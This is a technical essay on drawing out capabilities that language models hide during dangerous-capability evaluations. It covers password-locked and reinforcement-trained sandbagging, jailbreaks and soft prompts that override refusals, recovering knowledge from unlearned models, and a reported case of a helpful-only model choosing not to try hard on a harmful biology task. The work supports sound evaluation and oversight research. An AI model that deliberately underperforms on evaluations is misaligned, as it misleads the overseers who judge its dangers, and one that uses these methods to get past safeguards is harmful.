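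A simple control would show whether a soft prompt fails because no solution exists or because training doesn't find one. The experimenters could start the soft prompt at the password's own embeddings, which should recover the whole gap before any training. They could then add increasing amounts of random noise to those embeddings and test whether training still unlocks the model. If it does so only when it starts very close to the password, an evaluator who starts from ordinary words has little chance of success.

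Researchers should report the result of every run, because an average can hide complete failures. If soft prompts recovered 90 percent of the gap in 16 of 20 locked models and nothing in the other four, the average would be 72 percent. An evaluator deciding whether to trust a low score most needs to know that the method missed the skill entirely in one model out of five. That failure rate would apply only to locks like those in the experiment.

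### Does planted hiding resemble real sandbagging?

A password-locked model is a fairly realistic stand-in for one that a dishonest developer has trained to fail an evaluation. Whether it resembles a model that starts to sandbag on its own is less clear. Taylor and colleagues warn that password locks may be easier to undo than sandbagging that comes from a model's goals or its reasoning about the test. A model that understands what the evaluator is doing might adapt to her methods, whereas a password lock can only react to its prompt. But a model that has to reason about when to fail may do so in writing, which would make the sandbagging easier to catch.

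Taylor and colleagues also describe how a developer could accidentally cause hidden underperformance. Unlearning might suppress a dangerous skill without removing it. Training a model not to refuse might lead it to give deliberately poor answers instead of refusing openly. Schwinn and colleagues' unlearned models are probably better stand-ins for the first case than password-locked models are, because nobody trained them to reveal the knowledge when given a password.

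Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to get somewhat closer to natural sandbagging, though they still chose which behaviour to reward. They rewarded a model for wrong answers when the prompt indicated that it was being evaluated, varied the wording during training, and tested it with wording it had never seen. Its accuracy fell from about 85 percent to 4 percent, and reference-grafting recovered 99 percent of the gap. But when they trained a version that wrote longer answers, in three of the four usable runs no graft restored the skill without damaging the text.

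They also found that the internal direction associated with sandbagging differed between models that had learned it from a prompt, from fine-tuning and from reinforcement learning. A direction taken from a prompted model recovered almost nothing in a fine-tuned one. If the kinds of sandbagging that researchers induce in the same model differ this much, sandbagging that arises naturally could differ from all of them. An evaluator can reasonably distrust a method that fails on induced sandbagging, but a method that succeeds in every induced case could still fail on a model that learned to hide its skill in some other way.

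## Separating refusal from inability

The models in those experiments hid their skill by giving poor answers, whereas a released model is more likely to refuse openly. Refusals are easier to notice than sandbagging, but they still distort a capability score by an amount that depends on how the evaluator counts them.

### Two ways to count refusals

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 hacking tasks with an ordinary text prompt. The model refuses 70, solves 18 and gets 12 wrong. If she counts refusals as failures, the model scores 18 percent. If she leaves them out, it scores 18 out of 30, or 60 percent.

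The first figure is what an ordinary user would get with that prompt. It is also a lower bound, possibly a very low one, on the share of the tasks that the model can solve. The second figure is a fair estimate of ability only if the refused tasks are about as hard as the attempted ones, and they may well be harder. For example, a model might attempt exercises that look like coursework, which tends to be easier, and refuse those that name a real product.

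If *q* is the share of the refused tasks that the model could have solved, its ability on the whole set is

$$\frac{18 + 70q}{100}$$

That comes to 25 percent if *q* is 10 percent and 74 percent if *q* is 80 percent. The possible range is 18 to 88 percent, and the evaluator can't narrow it using the 30 attempts without assuming something about the other 70 tasks. Even for tasks like the 30 attempted, the sample is small, and the Wilson interval for 18 out of 30 runs from about 42 to 75 percent.

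Jin and colleagues see the same problem in ratings of how harmful a model's answers are, because these ratings cover only the answers the model gave, not all those it could have given. They therefore report knowledge, resistance to pressure and harm separately, without a combined score.

Accuracy among attempted tasks can also fall while the model solves more tasks overall. Suppose a soft prompt cuts refusals from 70 to 10 on a set of 100 tasks, and the number solved rises from 18 to 45. Accuracy among attempted tasks then falls from 60 percent (18 of 30) to 50 percent (45 of 90). The evaluator should compare results on the same tasks before and after. If the model now solves 20 of the 30 tasks it originally attempted and 25 of the 60 new ones, the soft prompt hasn't made it worse on the original tasks, and accuracy fell because the new tasks are harder for it.

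### Deciding what is a refusal

Some replies are hard to classify. For example, a model might decline to write an exploit but point to the faulty line of code. The grading instructions in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) treat a partial answer that includes harmful details as compliance. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) sorts replies into helpful compliance, unhelpful compliance, partial refusal and full refusal, then groups partial refusals with full ones. That grouping makes sense there because the requests were harmless, so any refusal was a fault. But an evaluator testing for dangerous capabilities could record the same partial answer as compliance or refusal, depending on which scheme they used.

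A model may also say that it has no way to run a command. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) labels such statements as capability limitations, separately from safety refusals, and reports the overlap because one reply can contain both. Searching for stock phrases would make the two harder to separate. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) detects refusals by phrases such as "I cannot", which would also match "I cannot find a flaw in this function", an honest admission of failure.

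On hacking tasks, the evaluator can avoid most of these disputes by recording separately whether the model refused fully, partly or not at all, and whether the exploit worked. A reply that objects to the task but contains a working exploit then counts as both a partial refusal and a success.

An evaluator shouldn't use a model's refusal rate to judge whether it can cause harm, because a model can become more dangerous while its refusal rate stays the same. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), an audit of 32 models on biological tasks, found that a model's ability to generate valid biological output strongly predicted how often it produced functionally harmful output (rank correlation 0.82). Among models that had not reached the ceiling, those that refused more often also tended to produce more harmful output. The paper's likely explanation is that more capable models trigger more partial refusals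 but still produce harmful output when they comply.

### Why the score went up

Learned input vectors can suppress refusals in models whose weights are public, as Schwinn and colleagues showed. A soft prompt may therefore raise a hacking score without making any answer better. It may also fix the format, so that the grading program can read exploits it previously rejected, or it may improve the exploits themselves. With *r* for the refusal rate, *f* for the share of attempts that the program can read and *a* for the accuracy of the readable ones,

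$$\text{score} = (1 - r)\, f\, a$$

Suppose that 6 of the 12 wrong answers in the example were unreadable. The original score is then 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 18 percent. With the soft prompt, every attempt is readable and the score is 0.9 × 1 × 0.5, or 45 percent. Of the 27 extra successes, 25 are on tasks the model used to refuse, and the other two are on tasks where its exploit used to be unreadable.

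The model never attempted the 25 tasks before the soft prompt, so the evaluator doesn't know whether it could already have solved them. The soft prompt may have taught the model the technique as well as stopping the refusals, so the end of the refusals may not fully explain the 25 successes.

An evaluator can help separate refusal from inability by pairing each exercise with a harmless task that needs the same skill but gives the model no reason to refuse. If the exercise asks for an input that takes over a program, the harmless task might present the same kind of flaw as a debugging problem and ask for an input that makes the program print a wrong total. The evaluator then runs both sets with and without the soft prompt.

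| Main effect of the soft prompt | Refusals on harmful tasks | Unreadable answers on harmless twins | Accuracy of readable answers on harmless twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| It removes refusals | Fall sharply | Little change | Little change |
| It fixes the format | Little change | Fall sharply | Little change |
| It improves the answers | Little change | Little change | Rises sharply |

If the model solves 48 percent of the twins without the soft prompt and 50 percent with it, the rise from 18 to 45 percent on the harmful tasks is mostly due to fewer refusals. If its score on the twins rises from 20 to 50 percent, the soft prompt has improved the answers, and she needs the controls described earlier to find out whether it taught the skill or revealed it. She should report the refusal rate, the share of readable answers and the accuracy on both sets, because a single score doesn't separate refusals,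 unreadable answers and wrong answers.

The comparison depends on the twins being equally difficult. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) reworded school mathematics questions to mention bombs and other alarming subjects. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8 percent of the reworded questions. Odd wording alone might make a question harder, so they also wrote a second version of each question about unicorns and magic potions, and kept an alarming question only if the model could answer the second version.

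This filter is sensible, but anyone who copies it should measure accuracy on the harmless versions again after filtering. A model that answers a question correctly half the time will sometimes pass the filter by luck, and will then appear to do worse on the alarming version even if the subject makes no difference. For hacking tasks, the evaluator could also test both sets on another model that refuses neither. If that model scores much higher on the harmless twins, the twins are too easy to be a fair comparison.

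### Accuracy lost along the way

A model that has stopped refusing may still not do its best work. Nikolić and colleagues measured this by making Llama 3.1 models refuse questions in mathematics and biology, then overriding the refusals with eight jailbreaks. Because the questions were harmless and had known answers, the researchers could compare the results with the original model's accuracy. They defined the loss, which they call the jailbreak tax, as

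$$\frac{B - J}{B}$$

where *B* is the accuracy of the original model and *J* is the accuracy of the jailbroken one on the questions it answers. The 70-billion-parameter model originally solved 93.9 percent of a set of school mathematics problems. The worst jailbreak cost it 91 percent of that accuracy, which would leave it solving only about 8 percent of those it answered. Yet fine-tuning the refusals away cost very little, so a large loss is not an inevitable result of removing refusals.

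Since *J* leaves out refused questions, it has the same weakness as the evaluator's 60 percent. One jailbreak with a small loss got answers to fewer than a fifth of the biology questions, and the model might have done worse on the rest.

More recent measurements suggest that the loss is smaller in stronger models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tried 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models, using five sets of harmless biology and science questions. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1 percent of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, given the most time to reason, lost 7.7 percent. Most of that loss came from the set of questions about cloning DNA, where its accuracy fell from 97.0 to 73.2 percent. On the other four sets, it lost an average of about three percentage points. The cloning scores are consistent with a test of 33 questions,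 so the large drop may be partly due to chance.

Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from size, even with a Llama model of 405 billion parameters. The two groups used different models and jailbreaks. Zhu's team also tried ten ways of asking each set of questions and kept the best result, which may have helped the stronger models more. Everyone on Zhu's team works at Anthropic, and they studied only Anthropic's models.

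Jailbreaks tended to lower scores more on tasks that required more reasoning, and the largest losses came when the model had to act over many steps. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 working as a biology research agent lost 40 percent of its score on average, compared with 8 to 15 percent on the question sets. Individual jailbreaks lowered the agent's score by 1.7 to 75.6 percent. Hacking is more like the agent's work than a quiz, so the evaluator shouldn't assume the loss will be small.

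Neither group tested a soft prompt trained on correct solutions. Such training penalises wrong answers as well as refusals, which might limit the loss. But inserted vectors can disturb a model, as Nordby's single vector did with TinyLlama.

A score obtained by suppressing refusals is a lower bound on what someone with the weights can achieve, but it may be a loose one. If a model could solve 60 percent of the tasks at its best, a relative loss of 7.7 percent would lower the score to about 55 percent, and a relative loss of 40 percent would lower it to 36 percent. A developer whose rule is to release the model if it solves fewer than half the tasks would wrongly release it in the second case. The evaluator can't fix this by scaling the score up, because the published losses come from other methods and other models, so the scaled figure would be a guess rather than a lower bound.

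### Testing a version that does not refuse

A developer can mostly avoid this problem by testing a helpful-only model, which follows instructions without the usual refusals. If a soft prompt raises that model's score, the cause is probably better formatting or more correct answers, not fewer refusals.

Switching off the filters around a model is a separate step from removing the refusals trained into its weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 explains that the two have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra classifiers, which are programs that detect dangerous topics. When a classifier detects a hacking request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fable 5 therefore scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, and an evaluator who tested it would largely be measuring Opus 4.8. Testing Mythos 5 avoids this problem, but the trained refusals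 remain.

For those, Anthropic used a helpful-only version in its red teaming, its trials with human participants and its automated tests on known biological weapons. It has also used one to separate refusal from inability when testing whether a model can run online influence campaigns. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the fully trained model refused, while the helpful-only version fell well short of the ability needed to run such a campaign on its own. The refusals alone would not have shown what the model might do if someone overcame them. In September, Anthropic again included a helpful-only version in this test for Mythos 5.1.

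Removing refusals does not always remove the aversion behind them. Anthropic had another model grade 2,440 transcripts from its tests of Mythos 5 for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance, and researchers read the nine that it flagged. In six, the helpful-only version considered refusing but decided to make a proper effort. In two others, on a biological task, its reasoning indicated that it would not try its hardest at the harmful part. These eight cases are under half a percent of the 1,700 transcripts from the helpful-only version, and Anthropic thinks the effect on its conclusions was probably small. However, the check would tend to miss a model that held back without writing anything suspicious.

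Redwood Research explains that a general aversion to doing harm should be easier to remove than sandbagging aimed at a few important evaluations, because the aversion will probably show up during helpful-only training if the developer includes some dangerous tasks, and the training can then correct it. Redwood suggests detecting targeted sandbagging by looking for scores that break from earlier models' trend, or for a model that fails easy tasks while solving harder ones of the same kind. These signs are useful only where evaluators can predict how well a model should do, which is difficult for unfamiliar skills.

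The helpful-only version may also differ in skill from the one the developer releases. Anthropic's came from an earlier stage of training, and the company says it did not directly compare the two versions' performance but expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. Refusal training itself may have little effect on other skills. When Nikolić and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model to refuse mathematics, its accuracy on humanities and social science questions went from 83.6 to 84.6 percent. But a model can gain skills in the later stages of training, and a score from an earlier version would not reflect them. Developers could check for a difference by running both versions on the harmless twins, which neither should refuse.

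An evaluator with access to both the released model and the helpful-only version should train a soft prompt on each. If the released model then reaches 45 percent accuracy and the helpful-only version reaches 60, the difference may be accuracy lost in overcoming refusals. If the soft prompt raised the helpful-only version from 40 to 60 percent, the 20-point gain is performance that removing refusals did not bring out.

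### Demonstrations too dangerous to write

For the most dangerous skills, the written solutions used to train a soft prompt are themselves a hazard. Exploits for flaws that vendors fixed long ago are fairly safe to collect, but step-by-step instructions for making a biological weapon could leak and cause the harm that the evaluation is meant to prevent. Few people could write such instructions, and their time is expensive.

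Evaluators therefore often use proxy tasks, which require similar skills for a harmless purpose. In one of Anthropic's tests, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease did better than all three teams with one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic considered this its strongest single piece of evidence about the model's ability to help with novel weapons, although the test had only six teams and the time saved was an estimate.

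Results on the rice proxy are indirect evidence about weapons. A model might be good at protecting crops but poor at the steps specific to weapons, in which case the proxy would overstate the danger. It might also sandbag only when the subject is a weapon, and the proxy would not detect that.

A soft prompt trained on harmless tasks doesn't learn to overcome refusals, because the model never refuses during training. It may then fail on harmful tasks because the model still refuses them, much as training on other tasks didn't stop Taylor and colleagues' models from sandbagging. Training on harmless proxy tasks therefore works better with a helpful-only model, and the evaluator should still record every refusal in the final test.

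She should also treat a successful soft prompt as dangerous material and store it as securely as the demonstrations. Sixteen vectors of 4,096 numbers take up about 130 kilobytes at two bytes per number, and anyone with the same weights could load them and get the same performance without repeating her work.

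## Evaluating without access to the weights

Many of the most capable models are available only through an interface that takes text and returns text, and nobody can train a soft prompt through that. Training requires a way to feed vectors into the input in place of words, as well as gradients, which only someone with the weights can calculate. Nordby counts this as a safety feature, because an attacker can't use a soft prompt on a model unless the developer provides both. He expects the method to be most useful inside AI companies and in outside evaluations that they authorise.

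An evaluator who can only enter text still gets a valid lower bound, because the best soft prompt would do at least as well as any text of the same length, but the bound is likely to be looser. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* tested 15 models on the fill-in-the-blank questions from LAMA. Handwritten prompts averaged 22.0 percent, text found by AutoPrompt 32.6 percent and soft prompts 43.4 percent. With the largest GPT-2, AutoPrompt reached 15.4 percent and soft prompts 47.8 percent. Some of that gap probably arose because training the soft prompts taught the model which answers are common. Always giving the most common answer would score 26.9 percent, about 21 points below the soft prompts.

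The evaluator may also be testing something other than the model she intends to test. For example, an older model answers hacking requests sent to Claude Fable 5, so a score from such requests is a lower bound on what a customer can get from the service but no bound on Fable 5's own ability. Providers can also replace a model or change its filters from one week to the next, so the date of a test matters. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4 percent of the full-text papers in their survey stated when the evaluation took place.

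*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, which lets an auditor send inputs and see outputs but nothing in between, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system. The paper adds that the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. Testing the service as customers see it is therefore useful for judging what a customer could do with it today. It is a poor guide to what a thief could do with the weights, since the filters run on the developer's servers and would not apply to a stolen copy.

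The table lists the main kinds of access, from the least to the most.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What a low score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Text in, text out | Write text prompts or search for them automatically | A better prompt may exist, or a filter may have lowered the score |
| Vectors in, probabilities out | Train a soft prompt by trial and error | Gradients might have found better vectors |
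| A fine-tuning interface | Train the model on her own examples | The provider's settings or filters may have limited the training |
| The developer runs her code | Train soft prompts and run most controls | The developer may have trained the prompts badly |
| The weights | All of the above, as often as she likes | Her search may still have missed the best prompt |

### Searching for text prompts

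In automated search, a program writes the prompts instead of the evaluator. It sends each prompt to the model with some training exercises, scores the answers, and makes variations on the prompts that did best. The search needs no special access. A prompt that works is also direct evidence of what an ordinary user could do by typing, which a soft prompt can't provide.

Searching for better text prompts usually recovers only part of what soft prompts can. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* tested both on an eight-billion-parameter model that had to find objects in aerial photographs, medical scans and other specialised images, with ten training examples for each of 20 subjects. On a detection scale from 0 to 100, handwritten instructions scored 11.3, the better of two search programs scored 12.5, and soft prompts scored 14.2. Text search therefore achieved about two-fifths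 of the improvement that soft prompts did. This fraction is only a rough estimate, because the scores come from single training runs on one model and soft-prompt scores varied a lot between seeds.

The evaluator also cannot prove that a search has gone far enough. Yu and colleagues' NP-completeness result holds even for a single question and answer. Their theory suggests keeping the prompt's length roughly proportional to the answer's. If a written exploit takes several hundred tokens, a search limited to one-sentence prompts may be too narrow.

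An evaluator who lacks gradients for a closed model can use an open model's gradients to search for a prompt, then try that prompt on the closed model. AutoPrompt allows this because it produces ordinary text, which anyone can type into another model. In *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, the text that AutoPrompt found using the smaller BERT scored 50.1 percent on that model, 47.0 percent on the larger BERT, 32.3 percent on the largest T5 in the study and 4.7 percent on the smallest GPT-2. The average over all 15 models was 26.9 percent, no better than always giving the most common answer.

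Mixing models sometimes helped a little. Using BERT to propose tokens and T5 to choose among them raised the average to 29.5 percent. Pairing BERT with a GPT-2 model made almost no difference, and pairing T5 with the same GPT-2 model did worse than using either alone. An evaluator could try prompts from several open models on the closed model. Success would be useful evidence that the closed model has a capability, but the evaluator could conclude very little from failure.

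### Moving a soft prompt from an open model

A soft prompt trained on an open model can be tried on a closed one only if the closed model's interface accepts vectors, and even then it usually fails.

Two models may have embeddings of different widths, in which case the vectors simply do not fit. Even when the widths match, the numbers don't mean the same thing. Suppose the first layer of a simplified network multiplies each embedding *x* by a matrix *W*. Someone builds a second network by rotating every embedding with a matrix *R* and adjusting the first layer to compensate:

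$$x' = Rx, \qquad W' = WR^{-1}, \qquad W'x' = WR^{-1}Rx = Wx$$

The two networks give identical answers to every typed question. But a vector *s* trained for the first network produces $WR^{-1}s$ in the second instead of $Ws$, and the two may be quite different. There is no reason to expect separately trained models to share a coordinate system, so a soft prompt trained on one may not work on another.

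*Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* tested soft prompts trained on one model on another, covering all 42 ordered pairs of seven models with the same embedding width. In 38 pairs, the soft prompt scored below 5 percent on the new model, compared with 40 to 48 percent on the model it was trained on. The other four pairs each combined a model with a smaller version distilled from it, and the scores ranged from 12 to 41 percent. The researchers suggest that these prompts transferred better because the distilled model's embeddings started as copies of the larger model's. A soft prompt might therefore still work on a fine-tuned version of the same model, which would help an evaluator who knew that a closed model came from an open one.

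Successive versions from one developer are an intermediate case. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* loaded prompts trained on Qwen3-VL-8B into the newer Qwen3.5-9B without changing them. The average score rose from 9.9 to 10.7. The same prompts reached 14.7 on the model they were trained on, so about 17 percent of the difference carried over. The prompts raised scores on 13 datasets, by an average of 2.9 points, and lowered them on the other seven, by an average of 3.1.

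Researchers have found ways to translate soft prompts between models. Su, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, projected soft prompts into the embedding space of another model. They also found that new training was much faster when it started from a prompt trained for another model or task. *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer* (2023) moves prompts between models through a "relative space" and reports that combining several source models helps. These methods might save an evaluator time on a model that accepts vectors, but neither lets the evaluator enter vectors into a model that accepts only text.

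### Turning vectors into words

An evaluator who can only enter text would have to turn the soft prompt into words. The simplest way is to replace each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest. On the smaller BERT model, this reduced accuracy on the LAMA questions from 48.3 percent to 1.2 percent. When the vectors had started as the embeddings of real words, the nearest tokens were always those same words, so the conversion recovered nothing that training had added.

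Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how little the nearest words need have to do with a soft prompt's effect. They set out to train prompts that did one task while resembling a text about something else. To the ordinary loss they added a penalty for distance from the embeddings of the chosen text:

$$\text{loss}'(P) = \text{loss}(P) + \gamma \cdot \frac{\lVert P - E \rVert^2}{L}$$

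Here *P* is the soft prompt, *E* holds the embeddings of the chosen text, *L* is its length in tokens, and γ sets how much the prompt's resemblance to that text matters. The experiments used a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, five classification tasks and 62 texts, which were either instructions for unrelated tasks or random sentences. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 92.4 to 91.9 percent, while the words nearest to the soft prompt overlapped with the chosen text by 98 percent. A reader who looked up those words might have found an instruction for an unrelated task.

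The experiment shows that a working soft prompt can lie close to almost any text, and the effect was stronger in larger models. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces misleading words, because the researchers forced the resemblance. Khashabi and colleagues warn that someone could hide a malicious prompt behind harmless-looking words. An evaluator who receives a soft prompt from someone else should therefore judge it by what the model does with it.

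Replacing a soft prompt's vectors with the nearest words sometimes keeps part of the effect. In the image study, the words retained about a third of the gain on the six datasets where they helped, and about a quarter over all nine. The researchers also asked the model, with the soft prompt in place, to describe the objects it was looking for, then condensed its descriptions into one instruction. The instruction scored 12.5, close to the soft prompt's 14.7. But the same procedure without the soft prompt scored 12.2, so nearly all the benefit came from asking for descriptions. An evaluator who tries this should run the same comparison before attributing the benefit to the soft prompt.

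### Training vectors without gradients

If an interface accepts vectors and returns probabilities, the evaluator can train a soft prompt without gradients. Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*, did this with RoBERTa, a model of 355 million parameters. Their soft prompts had 50 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. Trial and error works badly with 51,200 adjustable numbers, so they searched over only 500:

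$$p = p_0 + Az$$

The starting prompt $p_0$ and the random matrix *A* stay fixed. The program adjusts *z*, a list of 500 numbers, and *A* spreads each adjustment over the whole soft prompt. In each round, the program draws 20 versions of *z* from a bell-shaped distribution, measures the loss with each, and shifts the distribution towards those with the lowest loss. A limit of 8,000 calls to the model allows 400 rounds.

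Sun and colleagues report that, with a few labelled examples per category, this search beat handwritten prompts, gradient-trained soft prompts and even full fine-tuning. It may have won despite having less information because tuning 500 numbers is less likely to overfit a tiny training set than tuning 51,200. The smaller number would also help an evaluator show that the prompt revealed a skill the model already had, since the prompt has less room to encode a new one.

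Hacking would be a much harder test than the tasks Sun and colleagues used, which had between two and 14 possible answers, with a score for each returned by the interface. They point out that accuracy alone is a sparse signal. If an interface returned only text, the evaluator would have to count working exploits. With a model that solves almost nothing, all 20 versions might score zero, leaving the search no way to tell which was better. The evaluator could avoid this if the interface reported the probability the model assigns to a written solution, since that changes a little with every version.

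Ordinary commercial interfaces don't accept vectors, so the developer would have to build one that does for the evaluator. The developer might still prefer this to returning gradients, which would expose more about the model's internals.

### Fine-tuning and what it predicts

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains the model and gives them access to the result. This is often the strongest test available to an outside evaluator. She can use the same hacking exercises as for a soft prompt, and repeat the training with shuffled answers or only ten examples. However, the provider may reject training data about hacking, choose settings she can't see, or leave its filters on. Success is also weaker evidence of a hidden skill than success with a short soft prompt, because fine-tuning changes the weights.

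*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. With white-box access, meaning access to a model's inner workings, they can fine-tune the model, study its internal activity and use gradients to search for weaknesses. A year later, Casper and others tested how much difference such access makes.

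In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing a model from the inside could predict how it would respond to unforeseen inputs. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's knowledge of potentially dangerous biology. They kept eight versions from different stages of each method and added one model from earlier work. They tested all 65 models against five kinds of attack through the text input and six kinds of tampering, including trained changes to the input embeddings, changes to internal activity, and fine-tuning. Each attack had to work on any question, so it couldn't succeed by forcing one particular answer.

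The results below are percentages of multiple-choice biology questions answered correctly, for the original model and the best version from four of the methods.

| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting, a form of circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| Random misdirection | 26 | 34 | 57 |
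| Tamper attack resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 |

The rerouted model is the clearest example of what an outsider could miss. The strongest input attack raised its score by two points, while tampering raised it by 40. An evaluator limited to input attacks might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The last model in the table was more resistant, but the treatment had damaged it so badly that it struggled to write fluently.

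Some of the fine-tuning used biology papers, so it may have taught the models some biology. But it never took more than 16 steps or 128 examples, which seems far too little to teach a broad range of biology from scratch. Much of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

Che and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuning could give a cautious estimate of what input attacks can do. The better of two fine-tuning methods matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. For a stricter test, they used an attack from the British government's AI Security Institute that most of the team hadn't seen. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models.

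A developer can therefore learn a good deal about a closed model by fine-tuning it, even if customers will only be able to send it text prompts. But input attacks can exceed the fine-tuning score. The score was too low on five models in the stricter test, and on the original Llama the best input attack beat every tampering attack. The 65 models also all come from one base model, and most are successive stages of the same eight treatments, so sixty successes among them are much weaker evidence than sixty among unrelated models would be.

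The correlations are less useful to an evaluator than the comparison of scores. Models that were vulnerable to changes in their embeddings or internal activity tended to be vulnerable to input attacks too, as did models vulnerable to pruning, which removes some of the weights, or to fine-tuning on harmless text. The researchers used the results of four other attacks to predict each model's worst result under input attacks. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.77 when they used only input attacks and 0.83 when they could include tampering. The correlations were weaker for the institute's attack, but persisted for pruning and harmless fine-tuning.

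The study repeated the comparison on nine models that other developers had trained to refuse harmful requests or, in one case, to comply with them. Fine-tuning again tended to do better than input attacks, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation. The most important gap here is that the study doesn't show whether a soft-prompt score would be a cautious estimate, as a fine-tuning score usually was, even though the changes to the embeddings resemble a soft prompt.

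### Having the developer run the test

A developer can also keep the weights on its own machines and train the soft prompt there, using the evaluator's code and exercises. The evaluator should hold back the test set, because the developer could otherwise train on it or use it to choose among prompts, even by accident.

An outside tester can run the test herself through a text interface. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* describes a simple way to do this. After training a soft prompt, the researchers added each of its vectors to the model's embedding table as a new named token. Typing those names in the right place inserts the soft prompt, and the original model runs when they are left out. A developer could set this up for one outside tester, who could compare the model with and without the soft prompt but would not have access to the vectors.

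The developer has an incentive to train the soft prompt carelessly, because careless training lowers the score and a low score would clear the model for release. The evaluator should ask for the loss curves and results of every run, including failures. She can also send a second set of exercises based on a rule she has invented, such as the small programming language suggested earlier. If she knows that soft prompts can teach this rule to similar models, but the developer's soft prompt never learns it, something is wrong with the training code or settings. This test would catch a general fault, but not a developer who trained the harmless prompt properly and the dangerous one carelessly.

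An evaluator who has the weights doesn't need to rely on the developer's good faith. She can also follow up a failure immediately by moving the vectors, trying prefix-tuning or starting from different words. If she has to send the developer a request and wait a week to test each idea, she will try fewer of them, and a low score will be weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability.

### Why developers keep the weights

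Developers have good reasons to refuse access to the weights. A thief who copies them gets the model without its filters and can fine-tune away its refusals, and nobody can recall the copy. The weights are also the product, and access to them could reveal design choices useful to competitors. Sun and colleagues cite commercial considerations and the risk of misuse as common reasons for releasing large models only as services, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists lower risk as an advantage of black-box access.

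These are reasons not to send the weights to every evaluator, but they are much weaker reasons not to let one work under supervision. An evaluator could use the developer's computers on site, with no outside connection, and take away only scores and logs that the developer has checked for secrets. She could then use gradients without having a copy of the model. The developer would still have to trust her with some confidential details, as companies already trust financial auditors and contractors. Independence is the harder problem, since the developer would control the machines, see the tests and decide what she could publish. An agreement made before testing should settle what she may report, including which kinds of access she asked for and didn't get.

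The European Union's code of practice is indirectly relevant here because it requires elicitation that at least matches the state of the art. After Che and colleagues' results, a developer that could easily have fine-tuned its model would struggle to argue that a test using only text prompts met that standard. Leaving out soft prompts is easier to defend for now, because nobody has shown that they find hidden skills more reliably than fine-tuning does.

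Supervised access may become more common. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for third-party evaluators embedded in AI companies, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Both promises were less than a month old in early October. An embedded evaluator who could only chat with the model could do little more than one working remotely. To use soft prompts, she would need gradients, a version of the model without filters, enough computing time for dozens of training runs, and permission to publish a high score.
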